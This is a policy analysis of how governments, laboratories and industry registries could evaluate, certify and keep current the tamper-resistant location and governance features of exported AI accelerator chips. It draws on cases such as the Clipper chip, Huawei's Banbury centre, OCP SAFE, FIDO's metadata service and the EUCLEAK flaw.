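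Time is the bigger obstacle. If an evaluation takes 18 months and starts when a chip goes on sale, the vendor will have released the next chip six months before the certificate arrives. Across five vendors, laboratories would have seven or eight evaluations under way at any time. A vendor could start earlier by sending prototypes, but somebody would then have to check that the finished chip matched them. The vendor could also reuse one security block for three generations so that the laboratory examined only the changes, but a flaw like the one in Infineon's library would then affect all three.

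## Government evaluators and access to secret chip designs

A government can avoid some of the problems with paid laboratories by employing the evaluators itself. The United States and Britain already do this for equipment that protects their own classified information. These evaluators can examine closely guarded designs, but they publish very little about what they find.

### How the NSA evaluates Type 1 equipment

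A Type 1 device is one that the National Security Agency (NSA) has certified for encrypting classified information. Curtiss-Wright's *Data-At-Rest Encryption Series* (2023) notes that much about the certification process is classified. An archived NSA page lists three ways to enter the process: ordinary government procurement, a partnership agreement, or a program for commercial vendors. NSA's *Commercial COMSEC Evaluation Program* describes that program as a business relationship in which the agency and the vendor develop a product together.

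The NSA therefore gives vendors extensive design guidance as well as evaluating their products. This probably makes the products better, since flaws are easiest to fix at the design stage. But the evaluators then judge designs they helped to shape, and if they helped vendor A more than vendor B, a regulator could not tell that from the two certificates.

A government that evaluates products itself also has to choose which ones to evaluate. NSA's *TPEP Procedures*, written for an older programme that covered commercial computer systems, made "good market potential" one of the criteria for accepting a product. Applied to accelerators, that criterion would favour Nvidia over a newcomer, which might then be unable to export its chip because no evaluator had time to examine it.

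Little public information exists on how long evaluations take or how many people they require. Military Embedded Systems, a trade magazine, calls Type 1 certification "often very lengthy" but gives no figures. The best public evidence on staffing comes from the NSA's evaluation of Skipjack, a cipher it designed in the 1980s. *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) reports that dozens of evaluators tried to break the cipher, and many spent at least a year on it. If each new accelerator took two dozen people a year to evaluate, and five vendors each released one chip a year, the government would need 120 evaluators, twelve times the extra staff expected for the Chip Security Act.

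Britain's counterpart is a scheme called CAPS, in which the National Cyber Security Centre, part of GCHQ, helps companies develop cryptographic products for government use and evaluates them. Neither country appears to publish how many products fail evaluation or later turn out to have flaws, so outsiders can't check whether government evaluators miss fewer flaws than commercial laboratories.

Type 1 equipment also depends partly on staying in friendly hands. AFCEA, an association for military communications, says Type 1 is a poor choice for drones, for example, because an enemy can shoot one down and recover the equipment. An accelerator with a governance feature may be in the attacker's hands from the day it is delivered.

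### Two commercial layers

For drones and many other uses, the NSA offers an alternative to Type 1 called Commercial Solutions for Classified. The user encrypts the data twice, with two commercial products, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Each product must go through a Common Criteria evaluation under the American scheme, and its vendor signs a memorandum with the NSA. The agency publishes reference designs for common uses, such as mobile access and stored data. According to AFCEA, a proper system has half a dozen or more approved components from different vendors. Military Embedded Systems says this route is significantly faster and cheaper than Type 1.

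If each of two layers has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw and the flaws are independent, the chance that both layers have one is 1%. The NSA can therefore accept products that it would not trust on their own.

A regulator could try something similar with accelerators by requiring two signatures on every location reply, one from the vendor's own circuit and one from a security block that another company supplies to every vendor. Suppose defeating the vendor's own protection costs $4,000 per chip for vendor A and $50 for vendor B, and defeating the common block costs $1,000. Defeating both would cost a smuggler $5,000 per chip for A and $1,050 for B. B's chip would still be $3,950 cheaper to attack, but the common block would set a reasonable minimum of $1,000 for every vendor's chip, and the regulator would have to evaluate that block's design only once.

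The two layers would have to be separate in practice, because if the same secure boot process protects both, a flaw in it defeats both. A flaw in the common block would also affect every vendor.

### The Clipper chip

The United States has tried an expert review of a chip feature much like a governance feature. In April 1993, the government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with the Skipjack algorithm but let police with legal authority listen in. Each chip had its own secret unit key, and two government-approved agencies would each hold one part of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data called the law enforcement access field, which contained the chip's serial number and a copy of the call's key encrypted with the unit key. Police who intercepted this field could get both parts of the unit key from the agencies and decrypt the call.

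The NSA had designed the Skipjack cipher in secret, so the government invited eleven outside experts to examine it and report publicly. Five accepted. Brickell and colleagues met NSA staff in June and July 1993, received a complete description of the cipher and ran tests on a supercomputer at the agency. They acknowledged that an evaluation on the NSA's scale would have taken many person-years, so they concentrated on how the agency had designed and tested the cipher. They concluded that there was no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack through a shortcut, or that anyone would break it in the next 30 to 40 years by trying every key.

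Their judgement of the cipher has held up fairly well. The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, and cryptographers soon found a way to break a version with 31 of its 32 steps faster than by trying every key, but nobody appears to have published a practical attack on the full cipher.

The panel had not reached conclusions about the access field, the agencies that would hold the keys, or how well the chip resisted reverse engineering. Its members had looked into some of these, but parts of the escrow system were still being designed, so they left the rest to a final report, which they appear never to have issued.

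In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, showed that an owner could keep the strong encryption while blocking police access. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the NSA supplied the card for his experiments, asked only for interesting applications, and agreed that he could publish the results.

A Clipper chip would not decrypt a call until it received a valid access field from the other end. But the receiving chip did not have the sender's unit key, so it could not check the serial number or the encrypted call key, only a 16-bit checksum. A field of random data would pass that check about once in 65,536 tries, and a computer could make the tries automatically. The receiving chip would then accept a field that was useless to the police. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to about 4.3 billion tries.

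*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) described the flaw. NIST (1994) replied that the chip had met its "basic design objective" because it offered secure communications and still allowed lawful wiretaps. This was true for owners who used the chip as supplied, but an owner who wanted to avoid a wiretap had good reason not to use it that way.

The panel saw the classified design of Clipper's cipher, which protected the user. Blaze knew neither the cipher nor the details of the checksum, but he tested the part the police relied on. In this case the scope of the review mattered more than access. A regulator who hired experts to examine an AI chip's signature algorithm could likewise get a sound endorsement that doesn't show whether the chip's governance features resist attack. The review should also cover the verifier's software, since Clipper failed partly because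 of what the receiving end could not check.

### Who may see a chip's design

Access still matters, because evaluators who cannot read a chip's boot code may spend their time rediscovering how it works. The EU's certification scheme divides design information into classes, which also earn points when evaluators score an attack. ENISA defines them by how the vendor protects the information:

| Class | Who can see it inside the vendor | How outsiders can see it |
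|---|---|---|
| Public | Anyone | Freely |
| Restricted | Staff, under the vendor's control | Copies under a non-disclosure agreement |
| Sensitive | Particular teams | Copies or supervised access, under a specific contract |
| Critical | Teams with a strict need to know, in physically secured areas | Supervised access, under a specific contract |
| Critical+ | A few named individuals | Usually on the vendor's premises, after consulting the certification body |

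ENISA distinguishes between distributing information, after which the vendor can no longer control who reads it, and giving supervised access, which keeps the information on the vendor's systems. There is little point in distributing some Critical+ information, because nobody can interpret the files without the vendor's own design tools. This makes theft harder, but it also means evaluators have to examine the chip through software the vendor controls.

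Information keeps its class when it is shown to an authorised laboratory or certification body. Subcontractors that help make the chip count as part of the vendor's organisation, so site audits for an accelerator would have to include the foundry that manufactures the silicon.

Vendors also need a way to share evaluation results when one company's product contains another's. The laboratory that evaluated the component can write a shortened report, called an evaluation report for composition, for the laboratory that evaluates the combined product. It typically explains what the first laboratory tested and what the next layer must do to stay secure, without revealing the full design. The certification scheme controls who receives the report. ENISA estimates that testing a combined product that uses a certified chip takes one to three person-months, compared with about three for a new chip alone.

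If accelerator vendors A and B licensed the same security block, its designer would not have to reveal the design to either vendor. The laboratories evaluating the two products would start from the same report on the block, so the regulator would have the same evidence about that part of both. The regulator should make sure the rules let it read the report too, since ENISA reserves such reports for laboratories.

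### Britain's centre for Huawei's code

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre was one of the most ambitious attempts to give a foreign government access to a vendor's code. Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, opened it in Banbury in 2010 so that British networks could keep buying its products. Huawei paid for the centre, but the staff held British security clearances and worked to priorities agreed with GCHQ. From 2014 an oversight board chaired by a senior British official published a yearly report.

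Evaluators with this access found many problems. In 2019 the board reported that the software for one Huawei mobile base station had contained 70 full copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a common encryption library. Engineers fixing a flaw in OpenSSL have to repair every affected copy, and they can easily miss one. The board could give only limited assurance about Huawei's products. It blamed poor engineering, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe the Chinese state had caused the defects.

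A more basic difficulty was showing that the source code in Banbury was the code running on British networks. A compiler turns source code into a binary, the file that a machine runs. Engineers who compile the same source under controlled conditions should get an identical file each time, so they can check whether their file matches the one the vendor ships. Without a match, evaluators learn little about the product from even a perfect review of the source. Huawei's build process was so complicated and poorly controlled that the centre struggled for years to make this comparison.

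The British centre that evaluated Huawei's products could not show whether they were worse than competitors' products, because Ericsson and Nokia had no equivalent centre in Britain. A regulator would need to require the same access from every accelerator vendor, or the most open vendor would probably look the worst.

### Public short reports from SAFE

The Open Compute Project, a group that develops shared designs for data-centre hardware, introduced a lighter arrangement in 2023 with support from Microsoft and Google. Under its *Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement* (SAFE), a vendor hires an approved reviewer and lets it read the source code of the device's firmware. One Open Compute Project page lists reducing vendors' competitive objections to sharing source code as a goal.

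The reviewer starts with a threat model and then works at one of three scopes. Scope 1 covers flaws in the code and architecture, scope 2 adds the boundaries between components, and scope 3 adds physical attacks. *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to* (Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson, 2025) describes a recent project in which reviewers from the consultancy NCC Group disturbed a device's main chip to get past secure boot. They soon showed that such attacks were plausible. For circuits that hold long-term secrets, IOActive's *OCP S.A.F.E. Cybersecurity Services* (2026) recommends examining the chip's design code as well as testing the hardware.

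The vendor receives a detailed confidential report, and the public gets a short signed one that identifies the firmware by its hash, a digital fingerprint, and lists each flaw with a severity score. If a chip's location reply included the hash of its firmware, a verifier could reject any firmware that had no published report. Intel planned to demonstrate a similar check in October 2023, according to *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023). The hash identifies only the binary, so the reviewer still has to confirm that the source code produces it, and a hash cannot show that the silicon matches the design the reviewer read.

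SAFE has no pass mark. The vendor decides whether anything is published, and can choose not to claim the endorsement if the result is bad. It can also withhold findings while it fixes them, typically for up to 90 days, so a short report with no open flaws may mean that the reviewer found nothing, or that it found 30 flaws and the vendor fixed them all in time. Either outcome is good for security, but such reports are a poor basis for ranking vendors.

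A regulator could adopt some of SAFE's rules. Reviewers serve a one-year probation, must not belong to a company they audit, and must have no ties to firms that sell vulnerabilities. They can refuse to write the short report if the vendor withholds information. SAFE also requires the scope of each review to be public, so a regulator could see, for example, that vendor A had a scope 3 review and vendor B only a scope 1 review.

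In January 2026 the project added a list of requirements called S.O.L.I.D. Semiconductor Engineering's *How OCP S.O.L.I.D. Completes The Data Center Security Picture* explains that an accelerator's root of trust, the part that checks its firmware, must include protection against induced faults and side channels. If a device misses a requirement, the reviewer documents whether it is still secure. The requirements move SAFE closer to a common minimum, but they are deliberately general and do not state how strong an attacker the protection must resist.

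It is unclear how many accelerator vendors take part in SAFE. When it launched in 2023, AMD was among the first companies to prototype a short report, which covered its Instinct MI300X accelerators. IOActive's *Key Takeaways from the 2026 OCP APAC Summit* (2026) describes growing interest among device makers but does not name an accelerator vendor. A regulator could not yet use SAFE to compare Nvidia, AMD and Google.

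### Review under contract

A large customer can also make access a condition of purchase. Writing for IOActive (2023), a former security chief in Microsoft's cloud business recalls that every device had to pass a security assessment, by Microsoft's own staff or outside firms, before it could enter a data centre, and that Microsoft bought only devices with "clean" reports. This was hard to scale because every cloud company made similar demands of every vendor, and SAFE was created partly to avoid repeating the assessments.

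Buyers can check some things without seeing a chip's secret design. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a proposed standard for protecting advanced AI systems, would have organisations test a sample of accelerators before accepting them, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned firmware. Such conformance tests don't measure how well a chip resists attack, so a regulator would still need to see the design.

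An export regulator could make on-site review a condition of its licences. Its engineers would visit the vendor, read the boot code and the design of the security block on the vendor's computers, and leave without copies. They could also watch the vendor compile the firmware and take away only its hash, to compare with the firmware on shipped chips. This would avoid much of the trouble that Huawei's evaluation centre in Banbury had in matching the source code it reviewed to the binaries Huawei shipped.

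| Arrangement | Who reads the design | What the public learns | Link between source and product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei centre | Cleared staff whom the vendor pays | A yearly report on general findings | Hard to establish |
| SAFE | An approved reviewer whom the vendor hires | A short report, if the vendor agrees | Firmware hash, if the reviewer confirms the build |
| On-site review | The buyer's or regulator's engineers | Whatever the contract allows | Engineers can watch the build |

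On-site review gives the regulator the best control over what each vendor has to show, but visiting engineers have limited time and cannot easily use their own analysis tools. By contrast, evaluators at the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury could return to the same code for months.

### The risk of a leak

Every reviewer who sees a design is another person a rival company or foreign intelligence service could bribe, hack or recruit. Vendors are right to worry about this, but keeping the design in-house doesn't remove the risk. In 2022, hackers stole a large amount of data from Nvidia, including certificates it had used to sign software.

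Keeping each vendor's secrets in a separate review site can make a leak more likely than keeping them all in one centre. If each of five sites has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a given year, the chance that at least one leaks is nearly 10%, and a smuggler may need only one vendor's secrets. A single centre for all five vendors would be less likely to leak unless its own risk exceeded that figure, which is possible because it would be a much more attractive target. However, a leak there would expose every vendor's design at once and leave the regulator with no unaffected chip to fall back on. On-site review avoids both problems to the extent that it creates no new copies of the secrets.

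The damage from a leak also depends on how much the feature relies on secrecy. Brickell and colleagues concluded that publishing the Skipjack cipher would not weaken its encryption, but would let people build compatible devices without police access. A regulator should avoid approving accelerators whose governance features depend on secrecy in this way. It could tell evaluators to assume that the attacker already has the full design, and to treat any secrecy as extra protection. A leak would then do more harm to the vendor's business than to the location check.

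Vendors can go further by publishing the security block's design. Microsoft, AMD, Google and Nvidia developed Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-centre chips. NCC Group reviewed it under SAFE and published the full report. Anyone can read the code, so a second reviewer can check NCC Group's findings without a contract or a clearance. Each vendor still decides how to build Caliptra into its own silicon, and that integration needs a confidential review and physical testing.

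An open design would also help reassure foreign buyers, who have reasons to distrust a secret American evaluation. The NSA's job is to break foreign communications as well as protect American ones. In 2014 NIST withdrew a random number generator that the NSA had designed, after leaked documents strengthened suspicions that it contained a back door. The Skipjack panel could have done little to reassure foreign governments, since the cipher was classified and foreigners were barred from seeing it. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip, which Nvidia denied existed. The regulator acted partly because American politicians had proposed tracking features.

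A buyer in Malaysia might accept a location feature more readily if Malaysian engineers could examine it, as British engineers examined Huawei's code. The American government might object that this would show potential smugglers how the feature works. But a feature that is secure only while its design is secret probably won't resist an owner who has 10,000 chips and several years to attack it.

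## FIDO's registry and keeping certificates valid after updates

A vendor will probably update an AI chip's firmware several times after evaluators have examined it, and new attacks may appear even if the firmware stays the same. Whoever checks the chip's signed replies needs to know which models and versions are still secure enough. Websites have the same problem with login devices, and they share a public list that covers devices from many competing vendors.

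The registry belongs to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes standards for logging in without a password. A FIDO authenticator is a device or program that holds a secret key for each website and uses it to sign a fresh challenge when its user logs in. It may be part of a phone or a separate security key that plugs into a computer. When someone registers an authenticator, the website can ask for an attestation that identifies its model.

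### Five levels of authenticator

FIDO Alliance's *Security Certification* describes five levels. The two highest can rely on a secure element, a small chip built to protect keys.

| Level | Attacker | Who examines the product | Existing certificates that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Remote attackers who target many users, for example by phishing | FIDO's own staff, without a laboratory | None |
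| L1+ | Large-scale attackers of software | A laboratory that tests for weaknesses | None |
| L2 | Malware that has taken over the operating system | A laboratory that reviews documents | None |
| L3 | Someone who has the device and makes an enhanced-basic effort | A laboratory that tests for weaknesses | Common Criteria for a secure element, or GlobalPlatform's for a protected part of a processor |
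| L3+ | Someone who opens the chip and makes a moderate or high effort | A laboratory that tests for weaknesses | Common Criteria for a secure element |

L1, L1+ and L2 do not protect the key from someone who holds the device. That is sensible for logins, because most attackers are remote and want thousands of accounts. An export regulator would have to start at L3, and even that is probably too low. FIDO Alliance's *Authenticator Level 3* assumes the same enhanced-basic attacker as AVA_VAN.3. *Authenticator Level 3+* describes attackers who work on the silicon for weeks to months with professional laboratory equipment. That is closer to a smuggler's situation, but L3+ covers both moderate and high effort, so two L3+ products could still differ by a full AVA_VAN level.

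A higher level can involve less testing, since a laboratory tries to break an L1+ product but only reads an L2 product's documents. The vendor chooses the laboratory even at L3+, which creates the same conflict of interest as in the Common Criteria.

Giving credit for existing certificates should save the FIDO laboratory from repeating attacks on silicon that another laboratory has already examined. However, a flaw in a secure element can affect every authenticator that contains it. A regulator could similarly give credit for an accelerator's FIPS certificate or certified security block, after checking that the certificate covers the part the governance feature uses.

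### How a website uses the list

FIDO's metadata service is a single file that anyone can download. According to FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Service* (2025), each entry describes one model and includes its certification level, the root certificates for checking its attestations, and dated status reports. The Alliance signs the file and numbers each edition, so a website can detect a forged or outdated copy.

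During registration, the website looks up the device's model in the information the Alliance publishes and checks that the attestation's signature leads back to a listed certificate, as FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Metadata Statement* (2025) describes. The website then applies its own policy to decide whether to trust the device. A bank might insist on L3, while a discussion forum might accept any device.

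A status report can record a new certificate, a compromise or an available update, and can name the firmware version concerned. Most of these have an obvious counterpart for accelerators:

| Information in FIDO's list | Counterpart for an accelerator |
|---|---|
| Certification level, and version of the requirements | AVA_VAN level, attack scores for both phases, and version of the protection profile |
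| Root certificates | The vendor's root certificates, and where to find its list of genuine chips |
| FIPS certificate, with its physical level and expiry date | The same, with the module's boundary |
| Someone holding the device can extract its keys | The owner can extract the device key, with an estimated cost per chip |
| An attacker has compromised an attestation key | An attacker has compromised the vendor's signing key or a batch of device keys |
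| An update is available | The oldest firmware that the verifier may accept |
| Revoked | No new exports, and more inspections of chips already abroad |

FIDO lists the physical FIPS level separately because it can differ from the overall level. A separate listing would have helped with the comparison of Nvidia's and AMD's certificates. In August 2026, FIDO began to accept products certified against two newer versions of its security requirements onto the list (FIDO Alliance, 2026), so two products at the same level may have met different requirements. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024) has also changed, from version 1.2 to version 2, so an accelerator's entry should name the edition used for its score.

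The regulator could publish such a list and use it in its own location checks. A cloud customer could consult it before putting confidential data on a rented chip. But the regulator should set a common minimum for exporters rather than let each choose its own. A website that accepts weak authenticators puts its own accounts at risk, whereas an exporter may lose little when a smuggler defeats a chip's location check. Cautious customers could still ask for more than the minimum.

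### Where accelerators differ from security keys

A website can stop accepting one brand of security key without much disruption. But if a regulator listed Nvidia's current accelerator as revoked, a large part of American chip exports would stop, so companies and other governments would press the regulator not to change the chip's status. Deciding in advance what each status leads to would make that pressure easier to resist.

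FIDO also relies on honest owners. Many authenticators count their signatures, so a website can suspect that a key has been copied if the count doesn't rise. This works because the legitimate user keeps logging in with the original. A smuggler who had copied an accelerator's key would control both the original and the copy, and could avoid detection by not using the original.

Revocation is weaker for accelerators as well. FIDO advises websites to reject new registrations of a revoked model, and the user can buy another security key for tens of dollars. A smuggled $30,000 accelerator will keep computing even if its registry entry is marked revoked, and the vendor cannot recall it. But a single rogue accelerator should be easier to block than a single rogue security key. One version of the FIDO standard hides which device made a signature, so FIDO's method for blocking one device requires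 somebody to know its secret key. A regulator wants to identify every chip, so it can block one by its serial number.

The FIDO Alliance suggests downloading the list once a month. A website that does this could accept a compromised model for up to a month after the compromise is reported. For daily location checks, the verifier should fetch the list at least daily, which FIDO's service would allow.

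### Fourteen years of EUCLEAK

*EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described a flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library, which many security chips use to make signatures. The time one signing step took depended on secret data. An attacker who opened a device could measure its radio emissions for a few minutes and then recover the key with about a day of computing. The attack required expensive equipment and specialist skills.

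The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 high-level Common Criteria evaluations. Those evaluations were much weaker evidence than 80 independent attacks would have been, because the chips shared a library and laboratories reuse their own and each other's earlier results. For example, BSI (2024) records that the evaluators of one Infineon chip reused results from the previous year.

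Roche knew of no earlier side-channel attack on this type of calculation and needed two years, with long breaks, to develop one. This partly excuses the evaluators, although they could read the source code and Roche could not. Like ROCA, EUCLEAK suggests that several laboratories can miss the same weakness. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how NCC Group's engineers later worked on reproducing the attack for a client.

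| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 April | Roche contacts Infineon, BSI and the security-key maker Yubico |
| 21 May | Yubico starts shipping keys with its own library instead of Infineon's |
| 26 July | Infineon tells Roche that it has a working patch |
| 3 September | Roche publishes the attack, and Yubico issues an advisory |
| 9 and 14 October | BSI certifies Infineon security chips for computers with patched firmware |
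| 7 November | BSI issues a new certificate for the M7892, an older smartcard chip |

Yubico appears to have fixed the problem in about a month, but it was already replacing Infineon's library when Roche contacted it. Infineon needed 98 days to produce a working patch, which is probably a better guide to how long an unprepared vendor would take.

Yubico could not repair the keys it had already sold. It does not allow firmware updates, because an update mechanism could introduce new weaknesses. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) rates the flaw as moderate, at 4.9 out of 10, and rules out a general replacement programme because users can protect themselves by keeping hold of their keys. This precaution protects a key's owner from other people, but it doesn't help when the owner is the attacker.

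The flaw also let an attacker extract a YubiKey's attestation key and use it to make a fake that passed as genuine, so an organisation that accepted only YubiKeys could have accepted the fake. The same library was in a competitor's product, as Swissbit's *Security Advisory SB-2024-01* (2024) reports. A registry that listed each product's components would have let a website identify both affected brands at once.

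FIDO's list has a status for this situation, which indicates that someone holding the device can extract its keys. Neither Roche's timeline nor Yubico's advisory mentions any change to the YubiKeys' entries, and the organisations Roche contacted in April did not include the FIDO Alliance. A public list is reliable only if someone has a duty to report flaws to it, so the law should require accelerator vendors to report flaws to the registry. The registry should also accept reports from researchers.

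A website could also misread a correct entry. FIDO treats the newest status report as the current one, and an "update available" report is supposed to mean that the update fixes the earlier problems. But a YubiKey already in use cannot receive the update, so to tell whether a key has the fix, the website would have to compare the firmware version in the device's attestation with the fixed version in the list.

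### The certificates after EUCLEAK

BSI told heise online (*EUCLEAK*) that it had issued three new certificates for patched computer security chips and was still analysing other products. It had shared information through a disclosure process among European certification bodies, and it expected manufacturers to inform their customers. A company that bought a finished product might therefore hear about the flaw only if every supplier between it and Infineon passed on the warning.

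BSI's *Zertifizierte Produkte* lists seven Infineon chip certificates issued between October and December 2024. Some may have been routine renewals. The certificate for the M7892 permits three versions of its elliptic-curve library (BSI, 2024). Roche's survey of affected chips includes the two older versions. The third is new, with documentation from June 2024. The certificate number alone is therefore not enough to tell whether a product contains the new library.

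The older versions may be safe enough to certify if they are used under certain conditions. Infineon revised the manuals for a related chip's older libraries in August 2024, so developers may have received instructions for avoiding the problem. But a buyer would have to find out whether its supplier had followed them. An accelerator's registry entry should instead give each firmware or library version its own status.

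The M7892's previous certificate, from 2020, appears in sec-certs as "archived". A regulator needs to know why a certificate was archived, but the label doesn't show whether it expired, was replaced by a newer one, or covers a product with a serious flaw.

### Why a certificate covers one version

A Common Criteria certificate covers only the version the laboratory examined, because changing one line of code can create a way around the boot check.

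FIDO's list uses the opposite default, where a certification also applies to later firmware versions until a new status report appears. This suits vendors that often fix small faults, but it would let an accelerator vendor change the code that signs location replies and keep its old status.

The Common Criteria deals with changes through a procedure called assurance continuity. The vendor writes an impact analysis that lists the changes and their likely effect on security. If the certification body agrees that the effect is minor, it adds a maintenance report to the existing certificate. A major change requires a new evaluation, which can reuse results for the parts that have not changed. Vendors go through this procedure often. Roche's figures for four families of Infineon chips add up to 77 certification reports and 27 maintenance reports.

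A maintenance report does not establish that the product still resists the latest attacks, because nobody repeats the vulnerability analysis. Establishing that takes a re-assessment, in which the laboratory tries new attacks on the unchanged product. BSI recommends regular re-assessment, for example every year, when other products depend on the certificate, but does not require it. BSI does require the vendor to report any flaws the vendor learns of, and it limits how long the certificate lasts. These limits vary a lot; the M7892's new certificate ran for about a year, while the related chip's was due to last until July 2028.

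The EU's scheme, the EUCC, normally limits certificates to five years. Vendors must have a process for handling vulnerabilities, analyse how a reported flaw affects the certified product and tell the certification body. The body then reviews the certificate and can suspend or withdraw it if the vendor does not deal with the problem. BSI's *EUCC-3087-2026-04-0004* (2026) shows that the related Infineon chip received an EUCC certificate at the High level with AVA_VAN.5 in 2026, two years before its old one would have expired.

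| Scheme | Minor change | Urgent security fix | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria generally | Maintenance report | Usually a new evaluation that reuses earlier results | New evaluation that reuses earlier results |
| EUCC | Maintenance report | The vendor may release the fix while the laboratory re-evaluates it, if evaluators have approved its patching process | New evaluation that reuses earlier results |
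| FIPS 140-3 | A laboratory confirms that security is unaffected, and the programme lists the new version | A faster route for fixing a published flaw, which keeps the old expiry date | Partial re-test if the change affects less than 30% of the security features, otherwise full validation |

The EUCC's route for urgent fixes is the most useful for accelerators. During the original evaluation, the laboratory examines how the vendor develops, signs and installs patches. When a critical flaw appears later, the vendor can immediately release a fix through that process but must send it to the laboratory within five working days.

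### Old certified firmware or new uncertified firmware

Without such a route, certification can keep a known flaw in use. Yubico's September 2024 advisory listed the FIPS version of its fixed keys with the note "FIPS submission in process". An American agency that had to use a validated key could choose between an old one with a known flaw and a fixed one that had not completed validation. The same thing had happened with a smaller privacy flaw that May. Yubico fixed its ordinary keys at once, but *Security Advisory YSA-2024-02* (2024) said the fix for the FIPS series would come in the next release.

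Yubico's fix also replaced a library that laboratories had examined about 80 times with one that Infineon's certificates did not cover. It was still the right decision, because Roche's paper would make the old flaw public, while a flaw in the new library was only a possibility.

The same reasoning applies to accelerators. Suppose a published flaw lets an owner defeat the certified firmware for $50 per chip, and there is a 10% chance that a hurried fix contains an equally serious flaw. Attackers can certainly defeat the old firmware, but they have at most a 10% chance of defeating the new one and would first have to find the flaw. The regulator should accept the fix, but only provisionally, because a vendor could otherwise weaken an inconvenient governance feature in an "emergency" patch and delay the review for years.

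A smuggler would rather keep the old firmware than install an allowed fix, so the verifier should reject replies from any version with the flaw after a fixed date. Honest owners would need some notice, since updating thousands of chips may interrupt long training runs.

Even a compulsory update can come too late if the owner has already extracted the device key, because anyone with a copy can sign a false statement that the chip runs the new firmware. Some chips reduce this problem by deriving their signing key from a deeper secret and a hash of the firmware. An update then produces a new key, and the verifier can stop accepting the old one. But if a flaw like EUCLEAK exposed the deeper secret, no update would restore trust in the affected chips, and the regulator would have to rely on inspections.

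### False alarms from legitimate changes

A verifier that rejects every unfamiliar configuration will also reject some chips that nobody has tampered with. An NVIDIA advisory describes an example on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. When diagnostics find a faulty memory channel, NVIDIA's repair process can permanently disable it by programming fuses in the chip, so the customer can keep using the GPU instead of returning it.

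The repair changes the physical measurements that attestation checks. Drivers older than a certain version do not recognise the new measurements as valid, so attestation fails even though the security system is undamaged and unaltered. Nvidia stresses that this is not a security vulnerability and advises customers to install the newer driver.

If 1% of a site's 10,000 accelerators had received such a repair, about 100 would fail every check until somebody updated the driver, even though none had moved. Waiting for three failures in a row helps with brief network congestion, but it would not help here because the same chips would fail each time. A regulator that compared vendors by their failure rates might also conclude that Nvidia's customers were cheating more, when Nvidia had only found a way to repair more chips.

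A dishonest owner who had tampered with a chip could also use the advisory as an excuse and blame the memory. A customer can test that explanation by installing the newer driver and trying again, but a regulator should compare the measurements with its own verifier, because an accelerator's owner controls the host server on which the driver runs. To make that possible, each vendor should add the valid measurements for a repaired chip to the registry before it introduces the repair. The certification body could probably treat most memory repairs as minor changes.

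Changes to the registry can cause failures too. In August 2026 FIDO replaced the root certificate that websites use to check its list, and warned that websites that didn't update their software would be unable to validate it. At the end of the month it added a second certificate so that servers with only the old root would keep working until March 2029. If a chip registry made a similar change without a transition period, a verifier that missed it might reject every vendor's accelerators on the same day.

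### More flaws to review

AI models that can do expert work on software will probably speed up the search for flaws in accelerator firmware. A slow review of updates would then leave regulators relying on certificates for versions with known flaws.

Attackers exploit only a small share of reported flaws, but that is less reassuring for a governance feature than for a web server, because the chip's owner could exploit a flaw unnoticed inside a private building.

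The first certificate in the table came 75 days after Infineon had a working patch. If serious flaws in an accelerator's firmware appear at random, every *m* days on average, and a review takes *d* days, the chance that no new flaw appears during the review is e^(−*d*/*m*).

| Average time between serious flaws | 75-day review | 37-day review | 10-day review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 days | 69% | 83% | 95% |
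| 100 days | 47% | 69% | 90% |

If flaws appear twice as often, the review has to take half as long to have the same chance of finishing before the next one appears. A complete evaluation at AVA_VAN.5 cannot be that quick, so the laboratory would have to review only the changed code and whatever depends on it. Machine-checked proofs would help, because a vendor could rerun the proof after each change and the regulator could check it by computer.

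Vendors could also combine less urgent fixes into a single release. If five vendors each released one firmware version a month, the laboratories would do 60 reviews a year, however many flaws each version fixed. Urgent fixes would still need separate reviews.

### Rules that treat vendors alike

A regulator could give every vendor the same deadlines for the part of the chip between secure boot and the signed reply. The figures below are starting points for negotiation.

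| Subject | Rule for every vendor |
|---|---|
| Reporting | Report a suspected flaw in the governance feature to the registry within five working days |
| Patch deadline | Release a fix within 30 days if the attack is cheap to repeat on more chips, and within 90 days otherwise |
| Installation | The verifier rejects the old version 30 days after the fix appears |
| Provisional approval | The fix counts as approved for 90 days while a laboratory reviews it |
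| Re-test | Required after a change to the protected part, or when researchers publish a relevant attack on any vendor's chip |
| Expiry | Two years for new exports, with a re-assessment after one year |
| Public status | Approved, provisional, known flaw, expired or withdrawn, with the date, reason and affected versions |

Infineon would have missed the 90-day deadline by about a week, which suggests the limit is demanding but not unrealistic. Some flaws are in the silicon and can't be patched. For those, the vendor should have to propose another protection by the same deadline or lose permission to export new chips of that model. Chips already abroad would keep a "known flaw" status, and inspectors would check them more often.

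The re-test rule matters most for equivalence. If a team publishes an attack on vendor A's chip, laboratories should try the same method on every other vendor's chip, because A's may just have been the first one examined. With five vendors and two weeks per attempt, one new attack would mean eight weeks of laboratory work on the other four. The regulator would have to limit re-testing to attacks that could plausibly work on the other designs, and should itself decide which attacks qualify.

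Vendors would often argue that a change or a published attack did not affect their governance feature. The certification body could accept most of these claims quickly and have a laboratory check a random fifth of them. Gujarat used the same proportion for surprise checks on its pollution auditors. A vendor caught making a false claim could lose the right to provisional approval.

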